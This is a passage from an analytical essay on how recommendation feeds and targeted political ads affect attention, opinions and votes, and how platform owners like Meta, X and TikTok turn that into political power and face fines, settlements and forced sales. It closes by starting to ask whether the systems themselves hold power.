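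But a skill that several companies share gives none of them much of a lead. Meta needs good recommendations to keep its users, but its advantage over a newcomer may come mostly from the billions of people who already have its apps. When TikTok went offline in January 2025, Facebook and Instagram gained more than any other apps. An article in ProMarket used the outage to argue that a ban would raise ad prices on both. If so, Meta would earn more from ads without having improved its predictions.

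The experiments in the court case show that people switch between these apps. None of them worsened only an app's recommendations, as the researchers did with Bing's search results. The evidence that better prediction caused TikTok's growth, or Meta's recovery from it, is therefore still correlational.

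## Whether feeds and targeted ads change political opinions and votes

Feeds and ads could affect politics by changing what people see, what they think or how they vote. A new ranking can change which posts people see without changing their opinions, and people can change their opinion on an issue without changing their vote. The evidence is strongest on what people see, because software can record each post in a feed, and weakest on votes, because ballots are secret.

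### What people see

Around the 2020 American presidential election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, for three months from September 24 (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The others kept Meta's usual ranking. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both services, as we would expect if the usual ranking is good at predicting what holds their attention.

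They also saw a different mix of posts. On Facebook, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), posts from sources that shared the user's politics fell from 53.7% of the feed to 48.1%, and posts from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, so more of the feed came from the middle. Uncivil posts fell by almost half, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Meta's ranking had been showing users more uncivil posts and fewer posts from untrustworthy sources.

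*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) found that Twitter's ranking also amplified emotional posts attacking the other side, compared with a chronological feed. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents. A ranking doesn't have to work this way. On Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, researchers gave 2,000 Democrats and Republicans one of three rankings for eight weeks. Northwestern University (2026) reports that diversifying the feed reduced people's exposure to toxic posts, and that they enjoyed the service as much as before.

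*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) raises a serious objection to the finding about untrustworthy sources on Facebook. Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. These "break-glass" changes altered the feed that Guess and colleagues used for comparison, but their paper didn't mention them. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after election day.

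A rough calculation suggests that this objection weakens the finding but doesn't reverse it. People saw about 59 untrustworthy posts in the ranked feed for every 100 in an equal amount of the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's total by 24%, the total without them would have been 59/0.76, or about 78. The ordinary ranking would then have reduced untrustworthy posts by 22% instead of 41%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the fall began nearly halfway through the experiment, and Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy sources differently.

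*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their results and said they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had also acknowledged that a different ranking might have produced different results. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the public has descriptions of only 12 of the 63 changes. The descriptions come from a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. Meta withdrew some of the changes as early as November 30, while the experiment was still running.

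### What the 2020 experiments found about opinions

The chronological feed had no statistically significant effect on how polarised people were, how much they knew about the election, or whether they said they had voted. Polarisation here includes affective polarisation (liking one's own party and disliking the other). Researchers usually measure this with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100 degrees.

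Two other experiments from the same project also changed what people saw without measurably changing polarisation. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, and the other cut posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third.

This is good evidence that a few months of Facebook's ranking did not make its users much more extreme. It may be weaker evidence about other places and periods. Only 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook at the time was political news with a link, and people who have already watched a bitter campaign for months may be unusually hard to persuade. Meta also influenced which questions the academics asked. Michael Wagner, the outside professor who monitored the project, thought this had compromised their independence, although he praised the studies as rigorous.

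An experiment on individuals can also miss an effect that reaches everybody. Suppose a feed's ranking favors angry posts, and politicians respond by writing angrier ones. Participants given a chronological feed would see those angrier posts too, because they follow the same politicians. Comparing them with participants who kept the ranked feed would understate the ranking's effect on politics.

### Switching X's algorithm on

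All of these users already had Meta's ranking when the experiment began, so the researchers could only measure the effect of removing it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both adding and removing ranking. X let its users choose between a chronological feed and a ranked one, which was the default. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep using it for about seven weeks. X had no part in the study.

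| Feed before and during the experiment | Prioritised issues important to Republicans | Called investigations of Trump unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological throughout | 37.8% | 19.6% |
| Chronological, then ranked | 42.5% | 25.2% |
| Ranked throughout | 43.3% | 23.4% |
| Ranked, then chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% |

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased the priority they gave to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). It raised the share who considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2). Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, opinion moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction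 (0.04 to 0.21). Partisanship and affective polarisation didn't change.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The published figures imply that it changed the same index by between −0.03 and 0.06 standard deviations, so a reversal of 0.12 is very unlikely. The effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off therefore probably do differ in size.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The estimates for switching the algorithm on depend on only 1,206 participants, those who started with the chronological feed. With so few people, a change in policy priorities had to be at least 4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 2 points, any significant estimate of it would have been at least twice too large. The combined index is better evidence than any single question because researchers who use it can't pick out the answers that happened to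 move most.

### Newly followed accounts

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one. The share of posts by political activists was also higher in the ranked feed, at 27.3% compared with 21.5%, while the share from news organisations was lower, at 11.3% compared with 26.7%. Some people who saw an activist they liked followed that activist's account. They would still see the activist's posts if they later switched to the chronological feed, so the switch would change the political content they saw less than one might expect.

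The records of followed accounts fit this explanation. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the ranked feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those kept on the chronological feed, a difference of 3.7 points (interval 0.5 to 7.0). Only 556 people in this part of the study shared their account names, so the gap amounts to about ten people. However, the researchers also worked out what each person would see in a chronological feed after the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) for people who had used the ranked feed.

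This could reconcile the findings from X and Facebook. Facebook's users had used a ranked feed for years before 2020, so they had plenty of time to follow the pages and join the groups it showed them. Removing the ranking didn't undo those choices, so the algorithm had still partly shaped the chronological feed that Guess and colleagues tested.

But no one in the X experiment switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one and then back. The researchers inferred that the effect lasts by comparing different groups. About a quarter of participants had already chosen the chronological feed, and they may have been easier to influence in ways the survey didn't measure. Adjusting for age, education and other known differences didn't change the results. People may also have kept their new opinions whether or not new accounts reinforced them. And Facebook in 2020 differed from X in 2023 in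 ways unrelated to the direction of the switch, including how much politics people saw.

The study also doesn't show that anyone at X intended to make users more conservative. A ranking trained to increase engagement would favour conservative posts if they got more replies and reposts, even if nobody at the company wanted it to. Gauthier and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found the same tilt towards right-wing posts at Twitter before Elon Musk bought it. Owners can change a feed deliberately, but finding out whether they did requires evidence about their decisions as well as the posts.

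### Hostility between the parties

Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. In the summer of 2024, participants installed a browser extension that sent their X feed to a language model before they saw it. The model checked each post for eight warning signs, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged political posts with at least four. About one post in ten qualified.

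The researchers left the feeds alone for three days, then changed them for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed the flagged posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them. In the other, with 529 people, it added flagged posts, which raised exposure to them by 23%.

| Change to the feed | Change in warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
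| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both effects are small, and either could be close to zero. They are more convincing together because changing the feeds in opposite directions moved feelings in opposite directions. Oddly, though, adding 23% had as large an effect as removing 91%. The first few extra posts might matter most, or one of the estimates might be far off. People also reported less anger and sadness while using the calmer feed, but that difference was gone by the survey afterwards. Most participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

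Piccardi and colleagues compare the change to about three years of growth in hostility between American parties. They ran the final survey the day after the experiment ended, so the comparison makes the change sound more durable than the evidence supports.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer test, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. A control group kept the normal feeds, and a browser extension gave the rest one of five alternatives. Some of these favoured constructive posts or posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added news from reliable outlets.

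On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. They reduced a broader index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The two rankings with individually significant effects reduced it by 0.042 and 0.044. Support for political violence and knowledge of the news didn't change significantly. The averages may understate what a company could achieve, because the extension worked only on computers and people do most of their scrolling on phones. Only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed it answered the final survey, but the researchers found no sign that the dropouts biased the results.

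The new rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes, so X's own ranking didn't maximize the time people spent there. Participants reported slightly worse experiences overall, so people don't necessarily prefer a less hostile feed.

A feed can affect how people feel about the other party, even though the ordinary choice between ranked and chronological feeds has not been found to do so. In the experiment on X's own algorithm, switching to the ranked feed left affective polarisation unchanged. That switch showed people more posts from political activists, but also more entertainment and many fewer news stories, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed little besides the hostile posts.

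### Cambridge Analytica

Political ads let a campaign choose the message and the people who receive it. The best-known case involves Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign. It obtained Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, a University of Cambridge researcher who ran a personality-test app. Roughly 270,000 people used the app, which also collected data on their Facebook friends without asking them. Facebook later said up to 87 million people might have been affected. Cambridge Analytica claimed it could work out voters' personalities from such data and send each voter the most persuasive ad.

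Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, searched Cambridge Analytica's offices and reported its conclusions to Parliament in October 2020. It found mostly well-known statistical methods, applied to data from several commercial sources. The models had some success with people whose data had trained them but probably did much worse with anyone else, and the company's own staff doubted their accuracy. The regulator also thought the company had exaggerated when it advertised more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans. The US Federal Trade Commission ruled in 2019 that the company had obtained Facebook users' data by deception. Neither investigation measured whether the company's ads changed anyone's vote.

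Even a good version of the method would often choose the wrong ad. In the comparison of Facebook Likes with friends' judgements, the model's estimates of personality correlated at 0.56 with people's own test scores. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the model would put people on the correct side of the average about 69% of the time. A campaign with one ad for outgoing people and another for reserved people would therefore send the wrong ad to about three people in ten. Sending the intended ad to the other seven would gain the campaign nothing unless the two groups responded differently to the ads.

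### How much targeting adds

In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether matching ads to people makes the ads more persuasive. They showed a sample of Americans different ads about a policy and used machine learning to find out which ads worked best on which kinds of people. They then compared targeted ads with simpler strategies, such as showing everyone the ad that had tested best overall. When all the ads concerned the same policy, targeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the simpler strategies.

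That is a large relative gain on a small effect. If the best single ad moved support for a policy by 3 percentage points, targeted ads would move it by about 5. The advantage also appeared mainly on one of the two policies tested. Matching ads to more than one personal characteristic added no detectable benefit, though Cambridge Analytica had advertised thousands. If one characteristic is enough, a campaign can get most of the benefit from something as ordinary as a person's party or age, and so can its opponents.

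Tappin and colleagues also showed the ads to people taking a survey, who had a reason to pay attention, whereas people scrolling through Facebook can easily ignore a political ad. They measured support for policies immediately afterwards, and attitudes to a policy are usually easier to change than a choice between two well-known candidates.

### Ads and turnout

Ballots in the United States are secret, but public records show who voted. Aggarwal, Allen, Coppock and colleagues (2023) used those records in *A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment Shows How Digital Advertising Affects Voter Turnout*, which studied an $8.9 million social media advertising campaign in five closely contested states in 2020. For eight months, the campaign urged people who seemed persuadable to vote against Trump and for Joe Biden. A randomly chosen group received no ads from the campaign.

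The ads didn't change overall turnout. They seem to have raised it by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The standard errors were 0.2 and 0.3 points, so neither figure is precise. The two effects differed by 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 1.4. Public records can't show whether the ads also led anyone to switch candidates.

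*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), another study from Meta's 2020 project, removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the election. The experiment included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, opinions of the candidates, donations or turnout. Most presidential ads went to the party's own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money, so part of the reason may be that campaigns weren't mainly trying to win new supporters.

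This null result is consistent with the small effects in the advertising campaign. If half the Facebook users had their ads removed and 80% of each group voted, the margin of error on turnout would be about 0.8 percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily miss a change of 0.3 or 0.4 points.

The same project paid some people to stop using Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election. Leaving had close to no effect on turnout. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who left Facebook reported fewer net votes for Trump, though this result missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance. If the effect is real, using Facebook shifted votes in the same direction that X's algorithm shifted opinions. But the effect would also include the influence of everything else people do on Facebook, such as reading their friends' posts and joining groups.

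### What a small effect means in a close election

A change of a few votes in a thousand sounds trivial, but some elections are extremely close. Let N be the number of people whom a feed or campaign reaches. Let s be the net share who switch to the favoured candidate from the opponent, and t the net gain from turnout, which counts both extra supporters who vote and opponents who stay at home. The winning margin then changes by

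N × (2s + t).

A person who switches counts twice because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains one.

Suppose a campaign like the one in 2020 reaches a million people in one state, half of them leaning each way. If it raises turnout by 0.4 points among its supporters and lowers it by 0.3 points among its opponents, it gains 2,000 votes and the other side loses 1,500, which changes the margin by 3,500. The interval for the difference between the groups is 0 to 1.4 points, so the change could be anywhere from nothing to 7,000 votes. A change of 3,500 would have been more than enough to reverse George W. Bush's 537-vote win in Florida in 2000, but even 7,000 wouldn't have reversed Biden's 11,779-vote win in Georgia in 2020.

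Nobody has measured s, the net share of users who switch candidates, for feeds. Switching on X's algorithm changed views of the Trump investigations for a net 5.5% of people. If a tenth of them had also switched candidates, s would be 0.55%, and the switches among a million users would change the margin by 11,000 votes, almost Biden's lead in Georgia in 2020. But the true share may be zero. Partisanship didn't change in the experiment, and the opinions seem to have changed mostly among Republicans and independents, many of whom would have voted for Trump anyway.

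The calculation assumes that everyone reached responds like the average participant, that the effect lasts until election day, and that the other side doesn't produce an equal effect. For feeds, it also compares a million people using the algorithm with the same people if they had never used it. Most of X's users already have the ranked feed, so any effect on them has probably already happened, and switching the feed off before an election might not undo it.

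An effect of this size would also be very hard to find. An experiment would need about 77,000 people in each group to measure a candidate's share of the vote to within half a percentage point, unless researchers knew a lot about how the participants had voted before. The X experiment had about 600 in each of the groups that started with the chronological feed. The null results are therefore much stronger evidence against feeds and ads swinging millions of votes than against an effect of 11,000 votes.

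Planning to win by so few votes would be hard for the same reason. In a state with about 5 million voters, such as Georgia, an error of one percentage point in the polls' estimate of the margin is 50,000 votes. A campaign usually can't know in advance which state a few thousand votes will decide.

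## How owners turn money and attention into political power, and what limits them

The owners of feeds and ad systems can influence politics without changing anyone's vote. They can pay lobbyists, change what a feed shows, or withdraw a service from a country whose laws they dislike. They can also spend advertising profits on the technology that may replace feeds. Governments can fine them, order them to change a product, or force a sale, and have done all three since 2025.

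### Lobbying and elections

Meta spent $7.1 million lobbying the federal government in the first quarter of 2026, and Alphabet spent $4.1 million. These figures come from the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group critical of the industry, which took them from federal filings compiled by another group, Issue One. Fortune (2026) counted 86 lobbyists for Meta and 88 for Alphabet, so each company had about one for every six members of Congress.

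Lobbying spending varies from quarter to quarter. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that Meta spent $5.8 million and Google $3.6 million in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, Google was still regularly spending more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). These amounts are tiny for companies this rich, since Meta takes in $7.1 million every 15 minutes at its latest rate.

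Spending on elections is higher. According to the Tech Oversight Project, the industry has spent $190 million on super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. By February 2026, Meta had committed about $65 million to its own super PACs, according to The New York Times, mostly to help state politicians who favour light regulation of AI.

It is hard to know what the money buys. In July 2024, the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill on children's online safety that would have let minors opt out of personalised recommendations. Meta lobbied on the bill, and the House of Representatives never voted on it that session. But civil liberties groups opposed it, and the House Speaker said he was worried about free speech, so Meta's lobbying may not have been decisive.

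### Control of the feed

An owner can change a feed without asking anyone outside the firm. Facebook began showing less politics in its feed in 2021, and in 2024 Instagram stopped recommending political posts from accounts people didn't follow. In January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would recommend political posts again and stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States. He said users wanted more politics, but he also had reason to please Trump, who had accused Meta of censoring conservatives.

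Elon Musk's control of X is more personal. In February 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Musk was angry because President Biden's post about the Super Bowl had received about 29 million views and his own only 9 million. About 80 engineers worked on the problem, and the company multiplied the ranking scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. Platformer's sources were unnamed employees, but many users saw their feeds fill with Musk's posts at the time.

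Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, two Australian researchers, found that after Musk endorsed Trump on July 13, 2024, views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238%, more than for other prominent political accounts. But a gunman shot Trump at a rally the same day, and people may simply have become more interested in Musk, who was now campaigning for Trump.

To tell the two explanations apart, an outsider would need to know what the old ranking would have shown on the same day. X made such work harder in 2023 by ending free access to its data. Some researchers use fake accounts instead. Jinyi Ye, Luca Luceri and Emilio Ferrara ran 120 of them before the 2024 election and found that the feeds of new accounts leaned right. Their finding doesn't explain why, since researchers had found the same tilt before Musk bought the company.

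Musk's fortune came mostly from cars and rockets, not from better prediction of clicks. He used it to buy Twitter for $44 billion, which let him decide what the platform's recommender system was for. He also spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election.

### Withholding a service

In February 2021, Australia was about to pass a law that could make Facebook and Google pay publishers for news. Facebook blocked all news for Australian users, and also blocked the pages of some health departments and emergency services. It restored news about a week later, after the government agreed to changes, including a requirement that ministers consider a company's existing deals with publishers before applying the law to it. Facebook then signed several deals, but announced in 2024 that it wouldn't renew them.

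Canada passed a similar law in 2023 and did not back down. Meta began blocking news there that August and was still blocking it two years later. After the first year, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. Nearly a third of local outlets had stopped posting on social media. Yet early estimates by outside firms showed no drop in Canadians' use of Facebook.

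Meta could sustain the block because news made up only about 3% of what people saw in its feed. The publishers lost many more readers than Meta lost users. Google was in a weaker position because a search engine is much less useful without news, and it agreed to pay C$100 million a year.

A firm can also lose money by refusing to sell political ads. In October 2025, Meta stopped selling them in the European Union rather than follow new rules on labelling and targeting, and Google did the same. They gave up some revenue, but European campaigns lost one of their main ways of reaching voters.

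### Buying the next technology

Meta plans capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips for AI. The money still comes from advertising, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta-Chef setzt neue Aktienstruktur durch*. In the third quarter, Meta reported $32.8 billion in cash from its operations and $34.9 billion in capital spending. Operations therefore covered 94% of that spending, and Meta had $82 billion in cash and securities to cover the rest.

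Meta's ability to fund AI with its own money may matter more for its future power than lobbying does. If people start asking an AI assistant for things they now find in a feed, a company that owns the assistant can decide what it recommends. Few rivals can spend $35 billion in three months without first persuading outside investors.

But paying for a technology doesn't guarantee that people will want it. Meta expects to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 on Reality Labs, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. It has lost billions of dollars a year on this work since before 2021, when it changed its name to reflect it.

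### Zuckerberg's votes

In October 2022, Meta's shares fell by more than 20% in a day after it said it would keep investing in virtual reality despite falling profits. A normal chief executive might have had to stop, but Reuters Breakingviews' *Zuckerberg motivates supervoting stock resistance* pointed out that Meta's unhappy shareholders could do nothing except sell.

That is because Zuckerberg owns nearly all of Meta's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. When Facebook went public in 2012, he controlled 57% of the votes with 28% of the shares. By October 2026, he had 60.6% of the votes with 13.4% of the shares, according to CNA's *Explainer-Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). He has sold or given away a good part of his stake since 2012, but other early owners gave up their ten-vote shares faster.

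On October 21, 2026, Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares. In January 2027, each shareholder will receive one for every share they own. Meta can then sell more of these shares to pay for AI, or use them to pay staff, without reducing Zuckerberg's share of the votes. He can also sell some of his own without losing votes. Californians vote in November on a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. dpa-AFX reports that on September 9 Zuckerberg warned Meta he would put his Palo Alto house up for sale in four days unless they reached an agreement.

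In return, a committee of independent directors had proposed that Mark Zuckerberg's Class B shares lose their extra votes if he died, left the company or sold most of his stake. He refused, but agreed to limits on selling the new shares and to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for at least eight years. Ordinary shareholders had no say because he could approve the plan alone, according to Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026).

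The tax alone wouldn't have endangered his majority. If nearly all his wealth is in Meta shares, he would need to sell about 17 million of his 342 million shares to pay it. Class B shares become ordinary one-vote shares when he sells them, so his votes would fall from 3,413 million to 3,242 million and the total from 5,632 million to 5,478 million, leaving him with about 59%. Meta could also have issued roughly 1.2 billion more ordinary shares, almost half as many as already exist, before he fell to 50%. The new shares give him a wide margin for many years of AI spending, which suggests he is willing to risk very little.

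Alphabet is the model for this arrangement. Google announced non-voting shares in 2012, and its two founders have kept a narrow majority of the votes since then.

### The settlement over teenagers' mental health

Courts can overrule Zuckerberg even though shareholders can't. In 2023, a group of states sued Meta, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to make children use them compulsively and of misleading the public about the harm. The trial began on August 18, 2026. Eight days later, before Zuckerberg was due to testify, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $18.59 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. The court entered the judgment the same day, according to PPC Land.

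Hindustan Times' *Meta's $18 billion settlement to close US lawsuit* puts the guaranteed payment at $12.7 billion over ten years. Nearly all the rest, about $5.3 billion, becomes due only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and each pay a matching sum, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. According to Hindustan Times, this gives Meta a reason to lobby its rivals to join. Meta would certainly prefer that teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can't just open TikTok, but it saves $5.3 billion if the rivals refuse. The states have a clearer incentive to get the rivals to join, since they would then collect almost $16 billion more from the three companies.

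The product changes apply only to users under 18 in the United States. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes.

| Feature | Default for users under 18 | If rivals agree to similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time on Facebook and Instagram combined | Two hours | One hour |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
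| Notifications | None from 10 pm to 7 am or during school hours | Same |
| Personalised feed | Stays on, but users can choose a feed without it | Same |

Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night-time block. Meta must also hide the number of likes and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), an independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, systems and staff and will report to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general, while the courts keep the power to enforce the terms. EPIC, a privacy group that called the new commitments an improvement, says the audits last five years.

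Offering a feed without personalisation targets the prediction itself most directly, but it may have the least effect. Hardly any Google users switched when researchers made them choose a search engine, and Facebook users given a chronological feed spent less time on the platform. Few teenagers are therefore likely to look for such a feed, though parents can require it. The time limits are much stronger because they apply by default. Even so, American teenagers told Gallup in 2023 that they spent an average of about 0.9 hours a day on Instagram, so a two-hour limit probably affects only the heavier users.

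Meta can easily afford the settlement. Spread over ten years, $18.59 billion is about $1.86 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* reports that Meta's shares closed up about 1% on the day of the announcement. Florida's attorney general stayed out of the deal and called the payments "peanuts".

### New Mexico's $25 billion penalty

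New Mexico also stayed out, and its case over Cambridge Analytica shows how large a penalty could become. In September 2026, a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders about privacy, hate speech and related policies were misleading. The jury counted more than 43 million violations, based on how many people each statement had reached, according to *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026). State law allows up to $5,000 per violation, or more than $215 billion in total. On October 21, the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion.

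New Mexico has about 2.1 million people, so the $25 billion penalty against Meta is almost $12,000 per resident. The same amount per person in every state would total about $4 trillion, twice what Meta is worth, but most other states have already settled. Meta says it will win on appeal. It had asked the judge to cap the penalty at $3.45 billion, arguing that a higher one might scare businesses out of the state. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* called the ruling costly, but Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026) reports his view that it was unlikely to affect Meta's value much. The penalty equals a little over three months of Meta's recent operating profit, before the charge for the teenagers' settlement.

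### The forced sale of TikTok

In April 2024, Congress gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025 to sell TikTok's American business or see it banned. Lawmakers feared that China's government could obtain Americans' data or influence what TikTok showed them. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, mainly because of the concern about data.

ByteDance couldn't sell the recommender system abroad without a licence from the Chinese government. China had added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports in August 2020, when Trump was first trying to force a sale. China could therefore block the sale of the algorithm, while the United States could shut down the app if it wasn't sold.

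After TikTok briefly shut down in January 2025, Trump took office, declined to enforce the law and repeatedly extended its deadline by executive order. The sale closed on January 22, 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX each took 15% of a new joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the venture would count as foreign-controlled under the law. Investors already linked to ByteDance hold much of the rest.

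The new company has a majority-American board and is responsible for retraining the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, while Oracle stores and secures the software. But ByteDance's side kept the advertising and online shopping businesses. The algorithm also began as ByteDance's, and a Chinese official said in September 2025 that the deal would license it. That may conflict with the law, which forbids cooperation with the former owner on running a recommendation algorithm. The law lets the president decide whether the arrangement complies, and Trump declared that it did.

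The joint venture controls day-to-day ranking in the United States. ByteDance may still have influence through the licence, but outsiders can't measure how much. Within days of the sale, some users accused TikTok of suppressing videos critical of Trump, and California's governor called for an investigation. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Trump, so people who had worried about the Chinese government's influence on the feed could now have the same concern about the US government.

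### European decisions

The European Union has two main laws for large online services. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers risks to users and allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers fair competition and allows fines of up to 10%, or 20% for repeated breaches. For Meta, a 10% fine would be about $20 billion.

The actual fines have been far smaller. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the DMA for making people choose between paying for a subscription and accepting fully personalised ads. It fined Apple €500 million the same day over its App Store rules. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, partly for denying researchers access to public data and for keeping a poor public record of its ads. X challenged the fine in court.

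The orders behind the fines may matter more than the fines themselves. Meta agreed that from January 2026 Europeans could choose ads that use less of their personal data, without paying for a subscription. Apple's tracking prompt had already shown that losing data can reduce Meta's earnings. How much the new option costs Meta depends on how the company words it and how many people choose it.

The Commission has also begun to examine ranking directly. In January 2026, it extended its investigation of X to cover the company's switch to a recommender system based on Musk's chatbot, Grok. In February, it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. It suggested that TikTok might need to change its recommender system, which a fine alone would not require.

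The US government's support for American firms limits how far European regulators can go. In September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in an ordinary competition case, Trump threatened new tariffs. In December, his government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the United States.

### Why orders matter more than fines

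The record of fines supports the view that these firms absorb penalties and continue. AdExchanger's *Big Tech Barely Pays The Price; YouTube Ads Get Dynamic* sets a $5 billion American fine, a $1.3 billion European one and a $725 million class action against the roughly $720 billion that Meta's ad business had earned since 2018. Together they come to about 1%. (The European fine concerned transfers of data to the United States, not Cambridge Analytica, so it doesn't really belong in the same story.)

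Delay makes fines weaker still. If a practice added 1% to Meta's revenue, about $2 billion a year, and a regulator took six years to punish it, a $5 billion fine would leave Meta with $7 billion of the $12 billion gained, before costs. Meta could still come out ahead even if it knew from the start that it would be fined. New Mexico's penalty is large enough to outweigh such a gain, but it came about a decade after Cambridge Analytica used the data, and Meta hasn't exhausted its appeals.

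Governments have had more success when they controlled something the firm needed. India removed TikTok from its market within days, and the United States forced ByteDance to give up most of its American business. American states obtained time limits for teenagers that Meta had not adopted on its own. Canada's law couldn't make Meta carry news, because Meta needed Canadian news less than Canadian publishers needed Meta.

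Legal authority also does little unless a government wants to use it. Congress, the Supreme Court and a deadline weren't enough to force a sale of TikTok while the president preferred to negotiate. When he approved a sale, he had a large say in who took over the feed. The evidence suggests that large states can govern these firms but usually choose fines the firms can afford. Smaller states often can't do more than fine them, and Meta's own shareholders can't govern the company either.

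## Whether the systems themselves hold any power

Lobbyists, voting shares and control over a feed's settings all give power to people. To see what it would take for a recommender system to have power of its own, compare it to a steward who runs an estate for a landlord living abroad. The steward would have some power apart from the landlord's if one or more of these were true:

1. He pursues outcomes that the landlord didn't choose.
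2. He keeps some of the estate's income for himself.
3. He resists when the landlord tries to correct him.
4. The landlord can't practically do without him.

A bad result isn't enough by itself, because a steward can also ruin a harvest by mistake.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

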